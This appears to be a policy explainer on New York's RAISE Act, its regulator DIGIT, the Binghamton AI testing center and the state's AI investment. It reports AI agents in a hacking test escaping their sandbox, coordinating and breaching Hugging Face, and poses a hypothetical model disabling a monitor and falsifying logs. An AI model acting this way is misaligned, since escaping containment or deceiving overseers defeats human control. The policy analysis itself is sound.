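# Can New York Regulate AI and Profit From It? Hell Gate's Question and the Evidence

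## What Hell Gate asked, and why

New York State regulates artificial intelligence (AI) and also spends public money to become a center of AI research. Its main law on the most powerful systems is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly by the computing power used to train them. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, companies above a certain size that train these models. Each must have a safety framework, a document explaining how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A new state office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), oversees the law.

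On the spending side, Empire AI, a $500 million public-private initiative, supplies university researchers with computing power from machines in Buffalo. Governor Kathy Hochul brought the two sides together on 10 November 2026 by launching the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university in the state system, where scientists will use Empire AI's machines to test advanced AI systems. The next morning, the New York City news outlet Hell Gate ran *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026), a short item with a subheading about the state's "uneasy honeytrap dynamic".

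### A short item with a large headline

Hell Gate covers New York City, and its journalists own it. A guide to community media from the City University of New York, CUNY's *MANY VOICES, ONE CITY*, gives 2022 as the founding year. By its annual report for 2025, Hell Gate had counted more than 2,600 posts. In Hell Gate's *About Us* the owners describe an outlet that subscribers fund and that is "deeply skeptical of power". They take gifts and grants as well, but they give donors no say over coverage and publish the name of anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. (A reader could fairly ask for the same two safeguards at a state testing center with a private donor.)

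Hell Gate's AI piece is the lead item of its morning newsletter, Morning Spew, and is credited to the outlet rather than to a reporter. The four short paragraphs that can be read without an email sign-up contain no argument for the headline, so what Hell Gate meant by the question is a matter of interpretation.

Those four paragraphs are straight news. Hell Gate presented the launch as another step in Hochul's mission to "rein in artificial intelligence" in the absence of federal regulation, and described the center as the first of its kind in the country. About 80 scientists will test AI systems independently, with what Hochul called the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector. Greg Morrisett, the interim co-director, gave two examples of the work. One is to stop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments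 meant to contain them. Agents had escaped their sandboxes in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The other is to find good ways to judge the guardrails on AI companies' products. A $30 million gift and $25 million from the state and its university system will fund the center, which should be running by the new year. Once the RAISE Act is in force, the center's researchers will also assess the safety frameworks that companies send to the state.

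Other accounts of the launch differ from Hell Gate's in small ways that bear on the center's size and independence. Hell Gate wrote that the center will "employ" about 80 scientists. The local outlet FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) that it will "bring together" more than 80, which could describe professors who keep their jobs elsewhere. Hell Gate named a single donor, Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg who also chairs Empire AI's board. The governor's original announcement, which the State University of New York, or SUNY (2026), carried in January, credited a group of donors led by Secunda. Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, put the word "independent" in quotation marks and attributed it to Hochul's office.

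The open text supports only half of the headline. All four paragraphs are about "rein in," which is Hochul's phrase. Nothing in them supports "profit," and they give no figures for taxes, jobs or investment. The state's publicity, however, covers both halves. In the January announcement that SUNY carried, Hochul's office promised New Yorkers trustworthy AI and also said that the gift would help make the state a national leader in AI innovation. The state had already claimed both aims for this one center, so it is fair to ask whether they are compatible.

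### What "honeytrap" could mean

A honeytrap is usually an espionage trick in which an agent seduces a target to extract secrets or gain a hold over them. People also use the word loosely for any tempting offer with a catch. Hell Gate uses it in the subheading and web address but doesn't define it in the open text. The phrase can be read in two ways, neither of which is in Hell Gate's own words.

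New York may be the one setting the trap, drawing AI companies in with customers, skilled workers and public investment, then inspecting them once they arrive. This would resemble a honeypot in computer security, a decoy system that attracts intruders so that defenders can watch what they do.

Or New York may be the one walking into the trap. If the state comes to rely on the tax revenue, jobs and donations that AI brings, it can't be strict with the people who provide them without risking their loss.

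Neither reading fits the news of 10 November very well. Empire AI's machines serve university researchers, so the center would do little to attract a company that has its own data centers. The $30 million comes from a group of donors led by a co-founder of Bloomberg, not from a frontier developer funding its own regulator. The headline's wording is thin evidence, but it slightly favors the reading in which the state is compromised, because the state is the one that would "profit" and "too" suggests that it wants to have it both ways.

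### Hell Gate's earlier coverage, and the October hearing

By November Hell Gate had been writing about AI and New York's politicians for two months, mostly with a mix of alarm and mockery. *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (2026), by the reporter Jessy Edwards, appeared on 15 September. Its headline quoted Mayor Zohran Mamdani's words "Incredibly Alarming", and its summary line said he was "not too specific" about what the city could do. Six days later, in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (2026), Edwards reported that the state was exploring a way for companies or the government to turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards called this an about-face, since Hochul had weakened the RAISE Act a year before. In October Hell Gate covered the New York City Council's hearing on AI risk. Its preview, *Grilling the New Masters of the Universe* (2026), listed harms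 that New Yorkers already faced, including the loss of entry-level tech jobs and a rise in automated attacks on the city's payment systems. The day after the hearing, Edwards published *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs* (2026), whose full headline accused the companies' representatives of evading safety questions.

The hearing took place on 5 October. The Council is the city's legislature and has no part in state law, but the hearing showed how AI companies behave when New York politicians press them. All 51 members sat together as a Committee of the Whole, a format last used in 2022 for the arrival of large numbers of migrants. Speaker Julie Menin had called the hearing after Jacob Coxon, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight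 hearing* (2026), the city billed it as the first such hearing in the world. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, from the civic technology group BetaNYC, record just over ten hours and 106 speakers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at first declined to attend, but Hell Gate reported that they changed their minds after Menin threatened subpoenas. Meta came as well. The four companies sent senior staff rather than chief executives. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, and policy officials from the other three. Hell Gate wrote that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had ignored both the invitation and the subpoena threat, while Chen reported that it had responded to a subpoena but would probably send nobody.

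Former employees spoke first about the danger. Coxon told the Council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Company representatives answered that their systems already improve people's lives and that safety is their priority. In the sharpest exchange in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Menin asked each representative to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

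Jumaane Williams, the NYC Public Advocate (2026), an elected watchdog over city government, asked a more useful question for judging whether rules drive companies away. He asked the four companies which single guardrail they would fight hardest, and why, which is harder to deflect than a request for a general view on regulation. ABC News reported that the representatives were open to some of the Council's suggestions. The proposals under consideration included disclosure about AI tools, third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and a share of any fines for whistleblowers. This openness is weak evidence that companies would accept such rules, because it was expressed in front of cameras and committed the companies to nothing, and none of the proposals was yet law.

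### From the RAISE Act to January 2027

The order of events matters, because the state's direction changed in the middle.

- June 2025: The state legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- December 2025: Hochul signs a weaker version. The original banned companies from releasing unsafe models; under the final law, as Edwards summarized it, they need only give a warning in their safety plans.
- 21 January 2026: Hochul announces the Binghamton center and its funding.
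- 21 September 2026: Hochul sets out the next steps for the RAISE Act and raises the idea of a kill switch. DIGIT gets its first full-time employee, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. This is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as a deputy director.
- 23 September 2026: Krichevsky (2026), in *Hochul runs on halting data centers in new ad*, reports that Hochul is campaigning on her data center moratorium, a temporary restriction on permits for certain new data centers.
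- 5 October 2026: The City Council holds its hearing.
- 10 November 2026: Hochul launches the center. Hell Gate's item follows a day later.
- 24 November 2026: Hochul signs a ban on toys with AI chatbots in them and signals that more AI regulation will feature in her next State of the State address, as reported by Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*.
- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect.

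The federal government did little over the same months. President Donald Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement that largely lets the companies regulate themselves, according to an account carried by ABC News. Congress could still override New York through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

### Three questions in one headline

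"Can New York rein in AI and profit from it, too?" is hard to answer as it stands. A state does not make a profit in the way a company does, and the word could cover income tax from well-paid engineers, construction work, research grants or simply prestige. The headline also runs together three things that different evidence would settle:

1. Do rules repel AI companies?
2. Does the wish for revenue soften the rules?
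3. Can a state test an industry that it is also courting?

The best evidence of whether rules drive companies away is where companies open and close offices, whom they hire there, and whether they keep products out of a state because of its laws. Their statements to lawmakers are weaker evidence, because a company that dislikes a bill has good reason to threaten to leave even if it doesn't plan to.

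It is harder to establish whether the wish for revenue softens rules, because that depends on motive. The RAISE Act was weakened, but the reason is unclear. Hochul may have wanted to keep AI companies happy. The change also brought the law close to what California had already passed, and a governor might want matching rules for ordinary reasons. The tightening since September is evidence against the idea that revenue always takes priority. Hochul was by then campaigning on her moratorium, and the wish for votes can lead a governor to tighten rules despite the wish for revenue.

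These two questions are easy to confuse because a belief about one can determine the answer to the other. If Hochul's staff think that strict rules drive companies out, they may soften the rules whether or not they are right. New York could then end up with weak rules and no extra business. It could also adopt strict rules that every company complains about without any of them leaving.

The question about testing would remain even if companies stayed and lawmakers held firm. The worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to favor the industry it oversees, and this can happen without a bribe. Suppose the center's scientists find a serious flaw in a model from a company that is deciding whether to open a large New York office. Someone has to decide whether to publish the finding, when, and how to word it. It matters a great deal whether that person answers to the university, to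 the donors or to a governor who wants the office.

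## What New York's AI safety law requires

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January, and its text has changed since the legislature passed it in June 2025. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier text, so a summary from 2025 may describe duties that no longer exist. The New York State Senate publishes the new text in full as Senate Bill 8828.

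### Who has to comply

The law's coverage depends first on whether a model is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train. The count includes later work on the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting its behavior after the first round of training. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the first round and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage does so alone.

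A frontier developer is a person or private organization that has trained such a model or begun to, so duties can apply before training ends. The developer must itself have used that much computing power or intend to. A start-up would not qualify merely by adapting another company's model with a little extra training.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a giant parent company is large. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a new company could raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model but stay outside the category by selling nothing. Partly to close that gap, a bill that two lawmakers introduced in late October would measure development spending, with a threshold of $1 billion over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s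 RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

The act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research, and it exempts Empire AI, the state's own AI venture, altogether.

### Companies with no New York office

The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a company can fall under it without having an office in the state. Deploying a model means making it available for someone else to use. A California company that sells New Yorkers access over the internet has therefore deployed its model at least partly in the state, and it has the same duties as a company in Manhattan. A company that moved its staff from New York to New Jersey would also have to withdraw its model from New York users to escape the act.

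It is less clear whether the act covers models that a company uses only internally. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. If such a model runs only in California, for staff in California, it is arguably not developed, deployed or operating in New York. The argument for coverage is that the act requires large developers to report on the internal use of their frontier models, without mentioning where that use happens. That argument would be much stronger if engineers in a Manhattan office used the model every day. Opening a New York office could then add to a company's duties for its internal models, but not for models it already sells in the state. DIGIT or a court will have to decide whether the act applies.

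### What companies file and publish

The act has five main duties, and two of them reach every frontier developer.

| Duty | Who must do it | When | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with DIGIT | Large developers | Before operating in New York, then every two years | DIGIT publishes a list of registrants |
| Safety framework | Large developers | In place throughout, with a review at least once a year | Yes, with redactions |
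| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | At or before a model's release | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with DIGIT | No |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | No |

Registration is more like entering a business on a public register than obtaining a license. The codified section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires the company to give its names, its main address, any New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and a publicly traded company must list everyone who owns 50% or more. The section does not require information about the models' abilities and gives DIGIT no safety grounds for refusing a complete filing.

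A company's safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", must describe in detail how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those steps before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors and how it protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

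All this concerns catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
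- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The act does not cover the loss of entry-level jobs, which Hell Gate listed among the harms New Yorkers already face.

Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The state's leverage comes from requiring the company to "comply with" its framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. That also gives the company a reason to promise little, since the duty covers only what it promises. Publication partly offsets this, because rivals, journalists and researchers can compare frameworks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't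 quietly drop a commitment.

The transparency report is less demanding. A smaller frontier developer must provide only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent, if any, outside evaluators took part. The information can go in a model card or system card, which companies already publish with new models. Developers can publish the report at the same time as the model.

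A company may black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must normally explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years, but it has no general duty to send that version to DIGIT.

### What counts as an incident

The definition of a critical safety incident limits the reach of the 72-hour rule. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Under the first, the theft of a model's weights would not require a report until someone was hurt. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic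 risk. Deception during evaluations designed to provoke it does not count.

The July attack on Hugging Face, one of the events behind this autumn's alarm, shows how much the reporting rules leave open to interpretation. According to Narayan, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face. Unless someone was injured or the damage was enormous, such an event could be reportable only under the deception clause. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents had not deceived anyone, or that a hacking test was designed to elicit this kind of behavior. A regulator could answer that nobody designed the test to elicit an escape. Either reading is defensible, so a similar attack might never be reported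 to DIGIT as an incident.

The first report of a qualifying incident need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company may amend it later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. DIGIT may let companies follow a federal reporting scheme instead if its requirements are equivalent or stricter and DIGIT gets a copy.

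Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. DIGIT may share them with other government bodies, and Narayan proposes sending them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Starting in January 2028, DIGIT must also produce an annual report with anonymized totals. Someone who suspects that DIGIT has been lenient with a particular company will have little evidence to check, because only officials will be able to read the reports and summaries.

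### DIGIT and the attorney general

DIGIT collects registrations, receives the confidential reports and must review the incident reports that developers file. It can also write rules that require more information, such as follow-up reports after an incident, or that require companies to send it their frameworks. The statute itself only requires companies to publish them. DIGIT will need either a rule or the companies' cooperation if companies are to "send" frameworks for the Binghamton center's researchers to assess, as Hell Gate described.

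The statute places the office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and has it report to the head of that department. In February, the acting head, Asrow (2026), described DIGIT a little differently in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, calling it "a stand-alone office supported by DFS". Under the heading of innovation, Asrow told lawmakers that it would protect New Yorkers while reinforcing the state's standing as a place that invests in new technology. The RAISE Act gives the office no duty to promote the industry, but Asrow, who owes the job to Hochul, described it as serving both aims in Hell Gate's headline.

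Large developers pay the full cost of administering the act, which DFS divides among them pro rata, though the act does not specify the formula. The obvious drawback is that the money comes from the companies being supervised. But payment is compulsory, and the total depends on the cost of the work. If one company left New York, the others would cover its share, and DIGIT's budget need not shrink. A threat to leave should therefore worry DIGIT less than it would worry a governor concerned about jobs.

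Staffing is a more immediate weakness. Hochul announced Marc Gilman's appointment little more than three months before enforcement begins. Gilman previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches the subject at Fordham Law, according to Spangler. That is good preparation for checking whether companies have filed what they should, but judging whether a framework would contain a dangerous model also takes technical staff. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers have until 1 January to register.

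Attorney General Letitia James can sue a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, misses an incident report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT's fines are much smaller and cover only registration and unpaid shares. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the act.

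On 17 November James announced a unit for this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also help enforce other state laws, including those on chatbots and suicidal users. Hiring was still under way when EconoTimes reported the launch.

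New Yorkers elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so Hochul could not simply call off a lawsuit against a company she hoped to attract. But James's staff would often depend on DIGIT to learn of an incident, and DIGIT is only required to consider passing reports on. Her office can also learn of incidents from employees' tips, and in September it drew attention to a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry.

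### Access to models, and the power to stop a release

The act does not let the state stop a release on safety grounds. It also gives DIGIT and the attorney general no right to test a model, inspect its weights or see it before the public does. If a large developer found a grave risk in its own assessment, it would have to summarize the finding in its transparency report and follow its own framework. It could still release the model if the framework allowed it.

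The registration rule comes closest to a power to stop a model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share. But the specific penalty for not having a statement is $1,000 a day, and the company could cure the breach by filing its paperwork, however dangerous its model was. The attorney general might find broader powers in other statutes, which the act leaves in force. DIGIT probably could not create a power to stop a model through its rules either. The act refers to further "reporting or publication requirements for information", and an order to hand over the model itself would go well beyond that.

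Under the current law, the Binghamton scientists would need a company's consent to get early access to its model. The company could grant that access without first publishing a transparency report, because lending a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would go further, StateScoop reported, by having state-licensed examiners review companies' safety practices and allowing courts to restrict a model's deployment in New York.

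### A release in February and an incident in March

A hypothetical company has its headquarters in San Francisco, no New York office and revenue of $2 billion in 2026. New Yorkers already use its older frontier model. By 1 January 2027, it must have registered through DIGIT's portal, paid any share then due and put its safety framework on its website. If it releases a new frontier model worldwide on Wednesday 10 February, it must post its transparency report, including the risk summaries, online by the time of release.

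Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March, engineers discover that their company's new model has switched off a monitoring tool on the company's own servers and written false logs to hide it. Nobody is hurt, and nobody was testing the model for deception. Suppose the episode also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, since it would not be reportable otherwise. The servers are in California, but the act covers the model because it is on sale in New York.

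The report is due at DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 March. The statute's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, but also when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one did. A careful company would work to the earlier deadline, even if it would prefer to investigate for a week and count from its formal conclusion. If the engineers had instead found an imminent danger to life, the company would have had until Tuesday morning to alert a suitable authority.

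Around the end of March, the company also files its confidential summary of risks from internal use, unless it has agreed on another schedule with DIGIT. If it rewrites its framework because of the incident, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders may not learn of any problem until then.

If the company misses Thursday's deadline, James could sue for up to $1 million, or 0.05% of its annual revenue. If the company had also neglected monitoring that its framework promised, a court might treat that as a second violation, with a maximum penalty of $3 million more. The total of $4 million would be only 0.2% of revenue. The maximum penalty for a late report does not rise with each day of delay, so the company may worry more about a public lawsuit over an incident that would otherwise have stayed confidential than about the penalty.

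An independent developer with revenue of $400 million would have had the same 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident with the same model. It would have faced no fine under the act for reporting late, because those penalties apply only to large developers.

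## The governor's case that safety and growth support each other

Hochul presents AI safety and AI growth as a single policy. In the headline of her November announcement about the Binghamton center, she promised that New York would lead the nation in "AI Science and Safety". In SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), which carried the announcement, she explained why the state would do its own testing: "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." At its strongest, her position is that a government can't check companies' claims about powerful AI without its own machines and scientists. Those machines and scientists also produce discoveries and train skilled workers, so money spent on growth also pays for scrutiny.

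In January 2024, Hochul proposed Empire AI to make New York a national leader in AI research, according to Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024). When the legislature agreed to fund it, she told a gathering of industry leaders that "whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next chapter of history", according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*. The RAISE Act came later, from State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. In their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they too promised both safety and growth, describing a law that would protect people "while supporting innovation and economic growth".

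Hochul and her allies make four claims that don't depend on one another: trust makes AI products easier to adopt, public computing draws researchers and startups, clear rules reduce uncertainty for business, and New York's market is too large for companies to abandon.

### Trust and adoption

Tom Secunda, the center's lead donor, made the fullest argument about trust. In the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), he predicted that AI would improve health outcomes, strengthen public services and raise productivity. He argued that capturing those benefits "at full scale" requires independent researchers to test the systems and explain how they behave. This is plausible, because a hospital that can't judge an AI product itself may put off buying it, and a credible outside test could persuade it to buy.

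The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 750 chief financial officers. Immature technology was the most common barrier to adopting AI, at 42% of firms, followed by an untrained workforce and worries about privacy or data security, at 36% each. Independent testing could help with immature technology and data security. The RAISE Act would help much less because it concerns catastrophes, and a firm that fears leaking its customers' records learns little from a developer's plan for preventing biological attacks. The trust argument therefore supports the center more than it supports the law, provided that the center tests the everyday reliability of AI products as well as their most extreme risks.

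In early April 2026, 16.8% of New York businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% nationally, according to the Census Bureau survey that the comptroller's office cites. But the state accounted for roughly 9% of US use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with only about 6% of the country's jobs. Both can be true if a minority of firms, many of them in finance and professional services, use AI heavily. Neither figure tests Hochul's claim, since the law was not yet in effect and the center had not opened, but both will be useful for comparison in a few years.

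### Empire AI and the draw of public computing

Few universities can afford the computers that large-scale AI research requires, so Empire AI lets researchers at ten institutions share them. No companies are members. The members are the state and city public university systems (SUNY and CUNY), six private universities (Columbia, Cornell, Rensselaer, New York University, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester), Mount Sinai's medical school, and the Flatiron Institute, which is part of the Simons Foundation, a private research funder.

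The original plan was for $400 million, of which $275 million was to come from the state and most of the rest from universities and donors. The total has since passed $500 million, according to Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), which describes the money as public and private but does not give the amount of each. Hochul has called the project "a high risk but with a high reward", according to IoT World Today's *New York governor sets out AI ambitions at AI Summit New York*.

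The consortium is building its capacity in three stages:

- Alpha, which started up in 2024 with money from the Simons Foundation, has supported more than 130 research projects.
- Beta, a $40 million machine with Nvidia chips, came fully online in August 2026. It has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models and 40 times its capacity for running them.
- Gamma, the permanent facility at the University at Buffalo, should be complete by the end of 2027. Its waste heat will warm campus buildings.

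More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it opened, which is good evidence that academics want the computing power but doesn't show that anyone moved to New York to get it. In January, the Office of Governor Hochul said the Binghamton center would attract AI talent to the state. So far the state has mostly gathered talent it already had. The two interim directors, Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing, came from Cornell Tech and Columbia, and the 80 or so scientists are to come from institutions across New York. SUNY and Binghamton also promised a national search for permanent leaders and faculty, the most likely source of newcomers.

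The benefit to startups is even less direct. A founder can't join the consortium to train a commercial model, so startups would gain mainly by hiring its graduates or turning its research into products. In her August announcement, Hochul counted research projects but no new companies.

Frontier developers work on a much larger scale. The city comptroller's office put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at around $700 billion, mostly for infrastructure, which is enough to cover the price of Beta about every half hour. Empire AI is valuable because it lets academics do work that companies would otherwise do alone, or that no one would do. But the advantage it gives New York over other states may not last. The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, has announced regional AI computing hubs, which Hochul's office says follow New York's model.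 If the hubs succeed, researchers will have less reason to choose New York for its computers.

### Clear rules and a large market

Hochul also defended the changes to the RAISE Act by appealing to clarity. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the legislature's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed alignment with California's law as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy and creating clearer expectations". A month later, the group praised Hochul's proposal for DIGIT as a "clear, consistent framework" for businesses and residents (Tech:NYC, 2026).

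Praise for a new regulator from Tech:NYC, a trade group, suggests that much of the industry could accept the final law. But the group also had reason to stay on good terms with the governor, and it cited no investment that the law had brought in. Its argument was also narrower than Hochul's. The group liked the RAISE Act because it resembled California's law, and by that reasoning any rule unique to New York makes the state less attractive.

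More such rules may follow. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would add licensed examiners, and Wilson reported that Hochul would not stop at the AI toy ban. Willard and Campbell (2026) report in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* that she signed the five-year ban after vetoing another AI bill. Each decision may have good reasons behind it, but a company would struggle to predict New York's rules for 2028.

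The argument from market size is stronger. Hochul described the act as part of a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states when she signed it, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) likewise described New York and California as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on any. A developer that sells the same model everywhere will usually find it cheaper to write one safety framework than to treat New Yorkers separately. It could avoid the act only by withdrawing from the state. For Anthropic, that would mean giving up about 9% of Claude's US usage to escape a law whose maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

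Few companies would make that trade. But a company can keep its New York customers and put its next office in New Jersey, so the size of the market protects the state's rules more than it brings in jobs. It is also hard to say how much of this leverage comes from New York, because developers already had to meet similar requirements in California.

### Tax credits for a laboratory in Brooklyn

New York offers tax credits, as well as research and rules, to attract private companies. Radical AI, founded in 2024, uses AI and robots to search for new inorganic materials. Hochul announced in January 2026 that the company would turn part of Building 20 at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, an industrial park, into a headquarters and a laboratory able to run about 100 experiments a day. Brooklyn Paper's *Gov. Hochul touts Radical AI’s first-in-New York autonomous materials science lab* reported a cost of $4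 million and a promised 115 new jobs in materials science, AI and engineering. The company already employed more than 30 scientists and engineers.

Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, offered Radical AI up to $2 million in credits through its Excelsior Jobs Program. The credits are performance-based, so the company must deliver what it agreed to before it can claim them. The state should owe little or nothing if Radical AI hires nobody. The full amount for 115 jobs would come to about $17,400 per job.

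Whether that is a good price depends on the wages, which Brooklyn Paper described only as high. If each job paid $150,000 and brought in about $8,000 a year in state income tax, the 115 jobs would yield $920,000 a year, and the state would recover its $2 million in a little over two years. If half of those people would have worked in New York anyway, it would take more than four. If the company would have expanded in Brooklyn without the credits, the state would have paid $2 million for nothing. That is a real possibility for a growing firm that had a staff of 30 before the announcement, and performance conditions don't guard against it, because a company can earn the credits by meeting targets it would have met without them.

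The laboratory does show that New York can subsidize an AI company without being lenient on AI safety. Radical AI studies materials, and a firm of its size is very unlikely to train models anywhere near the RAISE Act's computing threshold. Hochul signed the act a month before the announcement, but the timing is little evidence of whether regulated companies will invest in New York, because the act almost certainly doesn't apply to Radical AI.

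### What a government earns from AI

If "profit" means public revenue, the laboratory in Brooklyn would bring in far less than Wall Street does. The securities industry paid $22 billion in state taxes and $6.7 billion in city taxes in one fiscal year, according to figures from Thomas DiNapoli, the state comptroller, reported by WSHU (2026), a public radio station. The $22 billion is roughly 24,000 times the hypothetical income tax from Radical AI's new staff. WSHU called the $22 billion income tax, but it probably includes other taxes, since HGAR's *Average Wall Street Bonus Rose 6% to $246,900 in 2025*, an article from a realtors' association, puts the industry's share at 19.4% of all state tax collections.

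Wall Street would pay most of this without AI, so the recent increase is more relevant. In the first half of 2026, securities firms made $45.9 billion before tax, up from $30.4 billion a year earlier and already more than the $45.3 billion forecast for the full year. DiNapoli's office attributed the growth largely to AI spending, mergers and heavier trading, according to *Wall Street profits climbed more than 51% in first half of 2026* (Ocasio, 2026). AI companies and their suppliers need money to build, and Wall Street charges fees for raising it. *Wall Street on track for record profits* (Peck, 2026) found that fees for selling new stocks and bonds had risen 68%, and that the biggest borrowers included the technology giants building data centers.

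Only part of that money came from AI. Peck traced much of the increase in new shares to the stock market debut of SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, and some of the trading to volatility caused by the war in Iran. DiNapoli's office named AI spending as one of three causes but didn't say how much it contributed. AI clearly contributed, but it would be wrong to claim that it raised Wall Street's profits by half on its own.

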